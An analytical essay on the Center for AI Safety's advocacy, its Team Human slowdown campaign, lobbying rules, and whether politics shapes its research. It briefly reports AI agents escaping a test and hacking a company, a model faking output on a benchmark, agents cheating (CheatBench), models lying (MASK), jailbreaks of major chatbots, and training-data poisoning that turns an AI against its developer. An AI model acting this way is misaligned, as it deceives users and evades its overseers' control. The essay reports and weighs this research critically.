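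Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had published a longer letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. None of those three company heads signed it. The Center's sentence was easier to sign because it didn't commit signers to a pause, a new regulator or any other remedy. The Center's short introduction said that experts found it hard to speak openly about the worst risks, and that the Center wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously.

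The signatures show that many experts thought the risk deserved serious attention, but not how likely they thought extinction was or which laws they wanted. Senate staff quoted the statement in their analysis of SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed the bill even though its chief executive had signed the statement.

Some critics suspected the companies' leaders of seeking publicity, or rules that would burden smaller rivals. The blogger thezvi replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their own employees from discussing existential risk, mainly through cultural pressure, and would be unlikely to do so if such warnings were marketing. That is a fair point, but a company might discourage its employees because it prefers its chief executive to control the message.

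### A magazine and a newsletter

The Center also funds AI Frontiers, an online magazine with Hendrycks as its editor-in-chief. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the magazine offers "expert dialogue and debate". It published Jason Ross Arnold's criticism of MAIM, so Hendrycks was willing to print a serious objection to his own theory.

The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja appeared in the same magazine. Below their essay, the magazine disclosed who edits and funds it and invited readers who disagreed to propose articles. Still, two of the Center's employees were defending a paper by the Center's director in a magazine that the Center pays for, so a congressional aide should not count the essay as independent support for the paper.

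The Center's newsletter reaches a more general audience, and the Center says readers need no technical background. It comes out about every two weeks and lists Hendrycks as a co-author. Most of it is news, with some argument about what governments should do.

### Team Human

In spring 2026 the Center advertised for a head of public engagement, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. That autumn it supported three projects for people who don't read policy papers. It ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and co-hosted a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, online creators, philanthropists and media executives. The third project, Team Human, began on 3 October. In a press release five days later, the Center said it wanted the three projects to "increase public pressure for regulatory action on AI safety".

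More than 60 creators lead the campaign, according to *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. They include Mark Rober, a former engineer who makes science videos, and the educational channel Kurzgesagt. Team Human names three other people, Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, as its founders, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026).

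Team Human says the creators received no money for signing. It acknowledges that the Center separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored. A creator may therefore have signed for free and also taken the Center's money for a video. Viewers deserve to know about that payment, though it doesn't make the signature insincere.

The two-sentence statement that people sign warns that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* sets out a fuller plan. Governments would track and guard AI chips and restrict how and when companies build new AIs. The United States, China and other major nations would slow down together, under a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

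Team Human also says it joins an earlier call to ban superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and it cites a petition by employees of AI companies. The table shows how much these demands differ.

| Statement | Main signatories | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority |
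| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians and celebrities | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | American support for developing ways to slow frontier AI deliberately |
| Team Human, October 2026 | YouTube creators and the public | A global slowdown through international agreements |

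People disagree about what some of these texts mean. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the October 2025 statement as a call for a moratorium, with 50,000 signatures. But one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it merely required adequate safety measures, as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The Center's description was closer to the text than Russell's, because the statement calls for a "prohibition".

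The employees' petition is much milder. By 6 October it had 1,386 signatures, according to Diario TI. The signatories want governments to have the means to slow AI development ready in case AI starts improving itself too fast. The petition does not call for a pause or for slowing today's models, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Team Human is careful to write that the employees asked the government to make a slowdown possible. Their signatures don't show that they want one now.

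### How much support does the campaign have?

Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI pointed out that this doesn't mean 300 million people, since one person can subscribe to many channels. The subscribers also didn't sign anything. Five channels account for about 165 million of the subscriptions, and Rober's alone accounts for 83 million.

The Center has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. It hadn't done so by 6 October, and its press release two days later gave no number of signatures. None of the headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) from 8 October to 24 November mentions a delivery, although a headline can easily omit one.

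The creators have different reasons for signing. Team Human quotes three of them at length. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines mentions the AI agents that escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked a company, Lindsay Nikole mentions the environment, critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos mentions misinformation. Slowing frontier AI development would most directly address the worry about escaped agents, but it would do little about misinformation from models that people already have.

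Polls suggest that the idea is popular. Team Human cites a September 2026 survey in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and thezvi cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. But the pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Legislators can safely ignore an opinion that changes few votes, so a campaign has good reason to try to make people care more about the issue.

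The strongest argument for an international agreement is that a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leading developers as increasingly worried about the pace but unable to act alone. If they act together, they may break competition law, a risk Amodei had raised. The Center's newsletter reported a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Governments can impose a common limit without that legal risk.

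President Trump is the most important opponent of a slowdown. According to the same newsletter, he said he would do nothing to "stifle" AI and called claims about its risks a "hoax". Some people who share the Center's fears also prefer another approach. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* described a dispute between advocates who want developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. A global slowdown would help the second group only if every serious competitor obeyed it.

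### Has the Center changed its mind?

Team Human's campaign arguably departs from the Center's strategy paper. "Superintelligence Strategy" rejected a voluntary moratorium, but Team Human asks governments to agree on a slowdown, and its two-sentence statement doesn't mention inspection or enforcement. One of the paper's three parts is about competitiveness, which Team Human's plan leaves out.

But the strategy paper objected to promises that nobody could enforce. In September 2025, a year before Team Human began, Hendrycks and Khoja called deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argued that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, and that inspections and sabotage together could then enforce an agreement. A simple form of this deterrence, which they call MAIM, needs no treaty, they wrote, but more stable forms include verification and enforcement.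 Team Human's chip tracking and watchdog would fit the later stages of this plan well.

The Center was also still arguing for deterrence in June 2026, when it presented a new paper on "AI betrayal" in its *AI Safety Newsletter* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). In AI betrayal, an adversary turns an AI against its own developer or users. It could, for example, plant text online with hidden patterns that the developer later collects as training data. Fear of this might deter a developer from letting AIs do its research, since a disloyal AI could pass its disloyalty on to its successor. The Center said the paper complemented "Superintelligence Strategy".

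The Center may have changed its mind between June and October, when runaway agents and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown changed the debate. More likely, it saw a chance to ask for an agreement that had seemed out of reach in 2025. Its announcements don't show which explanation is right. In the press release, the Center's president, Devin Kim, said that AI development had lacked "any meaningful democratic input or public accountability". That explains why the Center wants to involve the public, but the release doesn't mention the paper or deterrence.

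Even if the Center's view has stayed the same, its Team Human campaign doesn't specify who would enforce a treaty. The paper argued that a verified treaty would still fail unless someone threatened force against cheats. The campaign's nuclear comparison has the same weakness, because IAEA inspectors can discover that a country is breaking its promises but can't make it stop. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

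Team Human also hopes that voters will push governments to negotiate, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expected the fear of sabotage to do so. Voters may sway Washington and Brussels, but they have no comparable influence over Beijing. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, a modest sign that talks can start without open threats to data centres, though a dialogue is still far from an agreement to slow down.

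After voters in several states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026, the Center warned in its newsletter that better algorithms could make AI more capable without more computing power. It said AI might therefore become catastrophically dangerous before a shortage of data centres slowed it down, and that governments might have to regulate the development process itself. Critics of MAIM had already raised the point about algorithms as an objection to sabotage, and it also weakens the case for relying on chip tracking to enforce a slowdown.

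### When would the petition become lobbying?

Team Human asks for postcodes so that it can send people's signatures to their representatives. This probably doesn't count as grassroots lobbying under the 501(h) rules, because a general demand for a global slowdown doesn't refer to specific legislation. The table applies the same rules to some things the Center might do.

| What the Center might do | Probable treatment |
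|---|---|
| Sponsor a video about AI's dangers that mentions no legislation | Education |
| Give legislators the signatures and ask for a slowdown in general terms | Not lobbying |
| Give legislators the signatures and ask them to pass the Chip Security Act | Direct lobbying |
| Email the signatories and ask them to call Congress about that bill | Grassroots lobbying |
| Ask the signatories to write to the Commerce Department about rules it can make by itself | Not lobbying |

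Treaties are the hardest case because the tax rules treat a treaty that needs the Senate's consent as legislation from the moment the president's representative starts negotiating it. If American diplomats began negotiating a treaty to slow AI, the petition could become lobbying even if its text stayed the same. Foreign laws also count as legislation, so the Center could not avoid the lobbying limit by asking the European Union for a particular law.

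If the Center has not made the 501(h) election, the IRS would apply the vaguer "substantial part" test, and the Center's stated aim of public pressure for regulation could matter more. Either way, an email to signatories costs little beyond staff time, and the Action Fund could send it instead if it paid for the mailing list.

The Action Fund has not publicly joined the call for a slowdown, and the Center's press release on Team Human doesn't mention the Action Fund. Both campaigns support tracking chips, but a slowdown fits awkwardly with the Action Fund's emphasis on American leadership. A joint slowdown could preserve an American lead, since China would have to slow down too. But this would be hard to explain to an administration that talks of winning the AI race, and the Action Fund needs Republican votes for its bill.

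## Has advocacy shaped the Center's research?

Advocacy clearly shaped one of the Center's papers, "Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks wrote for officials to use. There is much less evidence that it shaped the others. Most of the Center's research tests AI models or tries to make them safer, continues work that Hendrycks began before he founded either organisation, and has no known link to a bill. Some of this research is awkward for the Action Fund. But Hendrycks leads the Action Fund and also has his name on most of the Center's papers, and the Center does little to tell readers about his dual role.

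### Does the Center choose topics to support bills?

InfluenceWatch makes the broadest version of this charge. It classifies the Center, and not just the Action Fund, as an "AI Regulation Advocacy Group" that produces research and recommendations to help officials regulate AI. But its June 2024 profile mentions none of the Center's papers and describes only one activity, the campaign for SB 1047, which the Action Fund sponsored. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the political magazine Palladium, similarly lists the Center among "lobbyists and activists".

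The Center for AI Safety has openly chosen some research topics with regulation in mind. In its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), the Center wrote that reducing the risks of AI "requires research and regulation" and that the two must happen "in tandem". It named advocacy as one of its three pillars, and for 2024 it planned "technical research to enable safety standards and regulations".

That isn't misconduct. A law can't sensibly require a safety test until the test exists, and plenty of doctors study smoking because they want people to smoke less. It would be much worse if the Center picked topics to suit a particular bill, or withheld results that weakened the case for one.

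The order of events can help test whether advocacy has shaped the Center's research. If it had, papers on a new subject would appear soon after the Action Fund took up a bill on it, and their results would nearly always support the Action Fund's position. If the research shaped the advocacy, the Action Fund would make new requests after the Center made new findings, and would drop a request when a study undermined it. If the same beliefs drove both, the research topics would be older than the lobbying, papers and bills would address the same dangers, and neither would reliably come first.

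The table pairs some of the main papers from *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the Center's dated list of its publications, with the nearest political step. "None known" means there is no public sign that the Action Fund or a legislative committee used the paper, though lobbyists may have shown it to legislators in private.

| Date | Paper and subject | Nearest political step | Which came first | Link |
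|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*: competition may reward selfish AI | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Paper | Same fear; no known use |
| April 2023 | MACHIAVELLI: whether AI agents behave ethically | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Paper | None known |
| June 2023 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Action Fund begins, July 2023 | Paper | Same dangers; no known use |
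| August 2023 | *AI Deception*: examples, and laws against it | SB 294, September 2023 | Paper | Recommends regulation; no known use |
| 6 February 2024 | HarmBench: tests of models' safeguards | SB 1047, 7 February 2024 | Paper, by a day | Same subject; no known use |
| March 2024 | WMDP: tests for knowledge that helps make weapons | SB 1047, February 2024 | Bill | Same dangers; no known use |
| July 2024 | *Safetywashing*: whether safety tests measure safety | SB 1047 in the Assembly | Bill | Awkward for the bill |
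| August 2024 | *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | SB 1047 in the Assembly | Bill | Addresses an objection to the bill; no known use |
| January 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam: very hard academic questions | Veto, September 2024 | Veto | None known |
| 5 March 2025 | "Superintelligence Strategy" | Advice on the AI Action Plan, 18 March | Paper | The Action Fund endorsed it and built its advice on it |
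| 5 March 2025 | MASK: whether models lie under pressure | Advice on the AI Action Plan, 18 March | Paper | None known |
| April 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | Advice on the AI Action Plan, March | Advice | None known |
| October 2025 | Remote Labor Index: whether AI can do freelance work | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Bill | None known |
| April 2026 | *AI Wellbeing*: signs of pleasure and pain in AI | Committee vote on the Chip Security Act, March 2026 | Vote | None known |
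| May 2026 | *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* | Committee vote on the Chip Security Act, March 2026 | Vote | Extends "Superintelligence Strategy"; no known use |
| September 2026 | CheatBench: how often AI agents cheat | Team Human, October 2026 | Paper | None known |

"Superintelligence Strategy" is the only paper with a documented political use. The Action Fund published its advice to the administration 12 days after endorsing the paper, so it had probably begun work on the advice before the paper came out. Otherwise, legislators seem to have paid more attention to the Center's campaigning than to its experiments. The Senate committee that analysed SB 1047 quoted the extinction statement, and the Center's website lists Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, as a signatory.

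The Center's main research interests predate its political work. Its list of 47 papers includes 14 from before the Center existed. Hendrycks co-wrote all 14, which go back to 2016 and mostly deal with making models more reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. He was already working on teaching AI human values in 2020. In September 2021, he and three co-authors published a research plan, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which covered withstanding attacks, spotting hazards, steering models and making their use in the world safer. HarmBench, MASK and CheatBench would all fit in that plan.

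Another 27 papers date from July 2023, when the Action Fund began, or later. Judging by their titles and summaries, most test AI models or propose methods for making them safer. Only two, "AI Deception" and "Superintelligence Strategy", recommend policies to governments in their summaries.

The timing of the Center's research looks most suspicious around SB 1047. HarmBench came out the day before Wiener introduced the bill. WMDP, which covers the same biological, chemical and cyber dangers as the bill, came out a month after. But WMDP took dozens of researchers to write, so work on it must have begun before the bill was public. Concern about these dangers was also common in Washington by then, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had covered them.

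*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards* is harder to dismiss as a sign of political influence. The Center published it on 1 August 2024, two weeks before an important Assembly vote. It describes safeguards meant to survive retraining, which, if they worked well, would weaken the objection that developers of open models can't prevent misuse. The campaign may have influenced the choice of topic, but the timing doesn't prove it, since the easy removal of safeguards was an obvious problem for safety researchers with or without a bill.

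A day earlier, the Center had published a paper that helped opponents of SB 1047. *Safetywashing* examined popular safety tests and found that scores on many of them rose simply because models became more capable in general, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. This partly supported Lofgren's argument that summer that the science of testing was too young to support a law. If the Center had timed its research to help pass the bill, it would have waited until September to publish the paper.

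*AI Wellbeing* would be an even stranger choice for a lobbyist. It argues that AI systems behave as if some experiences are good for them and others bad, and that researchers can measure and improve this apparent wellbeing, whether or not the systems are conscious. A White House memo had accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than families, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). A paper on improving the wellbeing of chatbots gives such critics more material and does not help the case for the Chip Security Act.

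The most telling evidence may be that the Center's list of papers includes none devoted to locating chips or to smuggling. The Action Fund has published about little except the Chip Security Act since September 2025, and opponents say that location verification is untested. A study of how well the method works would be very useful to the campaign, and the Center has plenty of AI chips and researchers. If the Action Fund set the research agenda, one would expect it to order such a study first.

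This gap also counts against the idea that the research drives the politics. No study on the Center's list explains why the Action Fund, which had asked for geofencing, later praised a bill that excluded geofencing. The record as a whole best fits the view that the research and the politics come from shared beliefs. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry about weapons, deception and loss of control, so they study these risks and lobby about them.

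A list of publications is limited evidence because it leaves out studies that the Center started and dropped. The awkward papers show that the Center publishes some unhelpful results, but it may not publish all of them.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center published one of its most awkward results in October 2025, about eight months after warning governments about superintelligence. The Remote Labor Index, which it built with Scale AI, measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them, or about 6 in 240. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes this performance as "near the floor".

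The researchers collected the projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists architecture, video, data analysis and 3D design among the types of work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. In one project, it must turn a scanned plan and some photographs of a building into a floor plan with measurements, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom.

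Human graders then compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require working directly with the client, so it covers only part of the freelance market and an even smaller part of all jobs.

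For a while, the 2.5 per cent figure was a good argument that the Center exaggerated, but it is now badly out of date.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | The Center and Scale AI |
| First half of 2026 | Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | The Center and Scale AI |
| By July 2026 | Fable 5 | 16.1% | The Center |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic's comparison |

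The last figure comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which also gives 21.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe took the numbers from Anthropic, which had just released Fable 5.2 and had an interest in a high score. But even the two lower scores are more than eight times the best result at launch.

The scores aren't fully comparable. For the round that Fable 5 won, the Center gave the agents a second AI that reviewed their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. Some of the rise from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent therefore came from more favourable test conditions rather than better models.

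An organisation that wanted to frighten people could use such changes to produce an impressive curve. The Center described the rise as a sign that AI agents were quickly becoming more useful to the economy. But The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* shows that it also reported facts that made the rise look smaller. The Center had graded only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects before the American government restricted access to the model, so it also gave a worst case. If about 35 projects passed, that is 16.1 per cent of 218 but 14.6 per cent of 240.

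The Center also tried replacing its human graders with AI, which would have been much cheaper. The AI graders scored Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high, so GPT-5.5 might have scored around 18 per cent instead of 6.3. They missed a case in which GPT-5.5 had faked an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still faulty. The Center kept its human graders, whose lower scores were less alarming.

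A separate test suggests some caution about the latest scores, because a model that completes two in five freelance projects to a client's satisfaction can still be a poor replacement for a colleague. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own employees' work. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

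The Remote Labor Index now helps the Center's case more than it hurts it, because scores have risen quickly. But the Center could not have been sure they would when it published the 2.5 per cent score. Publishing it is good evidence that the researchers were willing to measure something before they knew whether the result would help.

### One leader, few outside checks

A second complaint is that the Center and the Action Fund share people and aims, so neither can restrain the other. The critics are mostly right. Hendrycks runs the Center, is president of the Action Fund and is a named author of 22 of the 27 papers that the Center's list dates to July 2023 or later. If the Action Fund wanted a particular study, he would not have to persuade anyone else at the Center to consider it.

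Other researchers work on both kinds of project. Adam Khoja defended MAIM with Hendrycks and also helped write MASK, *Safetywashing* and the Remote Labor Index. Devin Kim co-wrote two papers in April and May 2026, shortly before he became the Center's president. But Krovi and Calvin, the Action Fund's best-known paid staff, are not among the authors on the Center's list. The overlap is mainly among senior leaders and in the Center's own policy work.

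*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, alleges a further overlap between the Center's research and politics. It reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center set up Humans First, a California campaign group that calls itself nonpartisan, and added a lobbying body two months later. Zhang co-founded the Center, and Agarwal was a lead author of MASK. If the report is right, two of the Center's researchers started their own political operation, which would matter in judging how separate the research is. However, the article gives no reply from the Center, and employees may campaign in their own time.

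The Dossier goes well beyond this evidence when it calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" meant to control what AI systems may say. It bases the accusation on the founders' jobs, their donors and its view of what safety rules would lead to. The Center's research suggests the opposite. In May 2026, it published a method for training models to treat similar questions about each political side consistently, so that they don't covertly push users towards one side.

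That paper could raise the opposite suspicion. The Trump administration had been complaining about left-wing bias in AI since 2025, so the subject was an excellent choice for a group that wanted its attention. But Hendrycks has studied the values of AI models since 2020, and the topic fits that earlier work.

Some checks come from outside the Center. Other researchers can rerun a published test to see whether they get the same scores. Reviewers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave MACHIAVELLI one of the talks reserved for their highest-rated papers. Many papers also have co-authors at universities, who have their own reputations to protect. These checks are good at catching bad methods but do little to influence which questions the Center asks. They also work less well for "Superintelligence Strategy", which has no experiment to repeat. Critics such as the RAND researchers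 and Jason Ross Arnold scrutinized that paper after the Action Fund had already taken it to Washington.

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. The Center's research page describes all of its recent strategy papers without mentioning the Action Fund. The advocacy section of the Center's 2023 review lists newsletters, press coverage and talks with governments, but not the Action Fund, the lobbying organisation Hendrycks began leading that year. The announcement of the Remote Labor Index lists the Center as his only affiliation.

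Many medical journals use a standard disclosure form that requires authors to report any leadership role in an advocacy group, paid or unpaid. Computer scientists have no equally firm custom, so the Center may not be breaking any rule. But a line saying that Hendrycks is president of an organisation that lobbies on AI would be easy to add, and it would matter most on papers that recommend policies, such as "Superintelligence Strategy".

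Sharing a leader isn't unusual. Kevin Roberts has been president of both the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Heritage Action, its lobbying arm. The American Cancer Society has also shared a chief executive with its lobbying affiliate, but panels of outside scientists review applications for its research grants, which limits the executive's influence over the science. The Pew Research Center is more separate from advocacy. It takes no policy positions, although the charity that owns it, the Pew Charitable Trusts, campaigns on many issues.

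The Center is closest to Heritage in how it is led, but much of its work is technical research like a university laboratory's, so an arrangement like the Cancer Society's would suit it better. Its research page lists principles for choosing projects, including a refusal to do work that makes models safer only by making them more capable, but does not mention an outside panel that applies them.

### Do the same donors run the research and the politics?

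David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the organisations tied to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Fox News reported similar accusations of a "coordinated" campaign in Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Similar criticism also comes from outside the right. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a well-funded coalition with considerable "media, and lobbying capacity", and names Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, among its backers.

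The Center depends on this money, so it has good reason to avoid annoying its main donor. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, supplied about 70 per cent of the Center's traceable grants for 2023 and 2024. The Dossier puts the total from Coefficient Giving, the organisation that directs much of Moskovitz's philanthropy, at more than $12 million.

Tallinn has a more direct connection to the research. He and Eric Schmidt are among the 31 people who wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which the Center published in October 2025. The paper proposes a way to measure how close AI has come to the abilities of a well-educated adult. A wealthy backer of AI safety thus helped write a paper on how fast the danger is approaching. The other authors include Yoshua Bengio and many university researchers, who would be hard for a donor to pressure.

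Industry-funded political groups also allege a commercial motive, saying that safety regulation will favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in that company. But this theory fits the history of SB 1047 badly, because Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the Action Fund's bill and never gave it more than cautious approval. In 2023, the Center's researchers also found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude, as well as those of GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2.

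There is also little sign that donors make everyone they fund say the same thing. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving used to be called, had given money to AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, according to a press report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). Two years later, three RAND researchers were among the first to criticise the Center's theory of deterrence. They may not have received any of that money, but their employer evidently didn't think it had to protect another of the donor's favourite causes. Wildeford and Delaney, who wrote one of the most damaging critiques of MAIM, worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Palladium lists beside the Center as part of the same lobby.

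People in the movement make the same point. One visitor to a conference on effective altruism told AFP that it was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", and that its members interpreted the values differently. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports the view that Trump and other opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider public worry about AI. They may well have that motive, but their claims about the money could still be right.

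A donor can influence a field without giving orders. If Good Ventures looks for groups that already worry about AI disasters and gives them enough to grow, the field will fill up with such groups without anyone coordinating them. Researchers who think the danger is small will find it harder to get funding to argue that. This biases which questions people study, even if every researcher is honest. The Dossier's evidence of grants and jobs supports this milder account, and it doesn't include an instruction from a donor about a paper or a bill.

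Half of the question can't be tested, because the Action Fund's donors are secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the same secrecy at Public First Action, another AI safety group, which passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to election committees. Transformer considers secrecy less serious in groups that work only on issues, as the Action Fund did in 2024. But the Action Fund wants AI companies to tell the public more about their risks, and it could set an example by voluntarily naming its large donors.

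### Did the search for allies change the message?

Some supporters of AI safety worry instead that advocates end up saying what their allies want to hear. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that a "narrow strand of tactical thinking" dominates the few AI safety groups in Washington. These groups allied with labour unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He says this coalition then made it hard for them to consider a federal bill that offered real safety gains but would have overridden many state laws.

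Leicht's main example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, and his complaint isn't about generals. But the problem he describes could also affect an organisation that seeks allies among people who worry about China. Those allies would welcome warnings about Chinese AI and be less pleased to hear that America should slow down too.

The Center's language did change. In 2023, it helped arrange AI safety talks at China's largest AI conference, in Shanghai, which it said reached more than 30,000 viewers, and it promised projects to improve international coordination. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published that June, listed four main sources of danger: malicious use, races between companies or countries, careless organisations and AI that escapes control. "Superintelligence Strategy" later focused mainly on terrorists, rival states and AI that escapes control, and its main list no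 longer included careless organisations, the danger that SB 1047 had tried to address.

In between, SB 1047 had failed and an administration with little interest in regulating companies had taken office. Hendrycks wrote the paper for national security officials, and that audience probably affected what he chose to emphasise.

He also had reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. Chinese developers had nearly caught up, so rules for American companies were less sufficient on their own. He had included races between countries among his four dangers since 2023, so he didn't invent the subject for a new administration. The paper also argued against an American race for superintelligence and asked the United States to leave its own data centres open to attack, which was unwelcome to its audience.

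The message changed more between the paper and the lobbying. The Action Fund's summary of its advice to the administration included the means of sabotage but left out the paper's safeguards against war.
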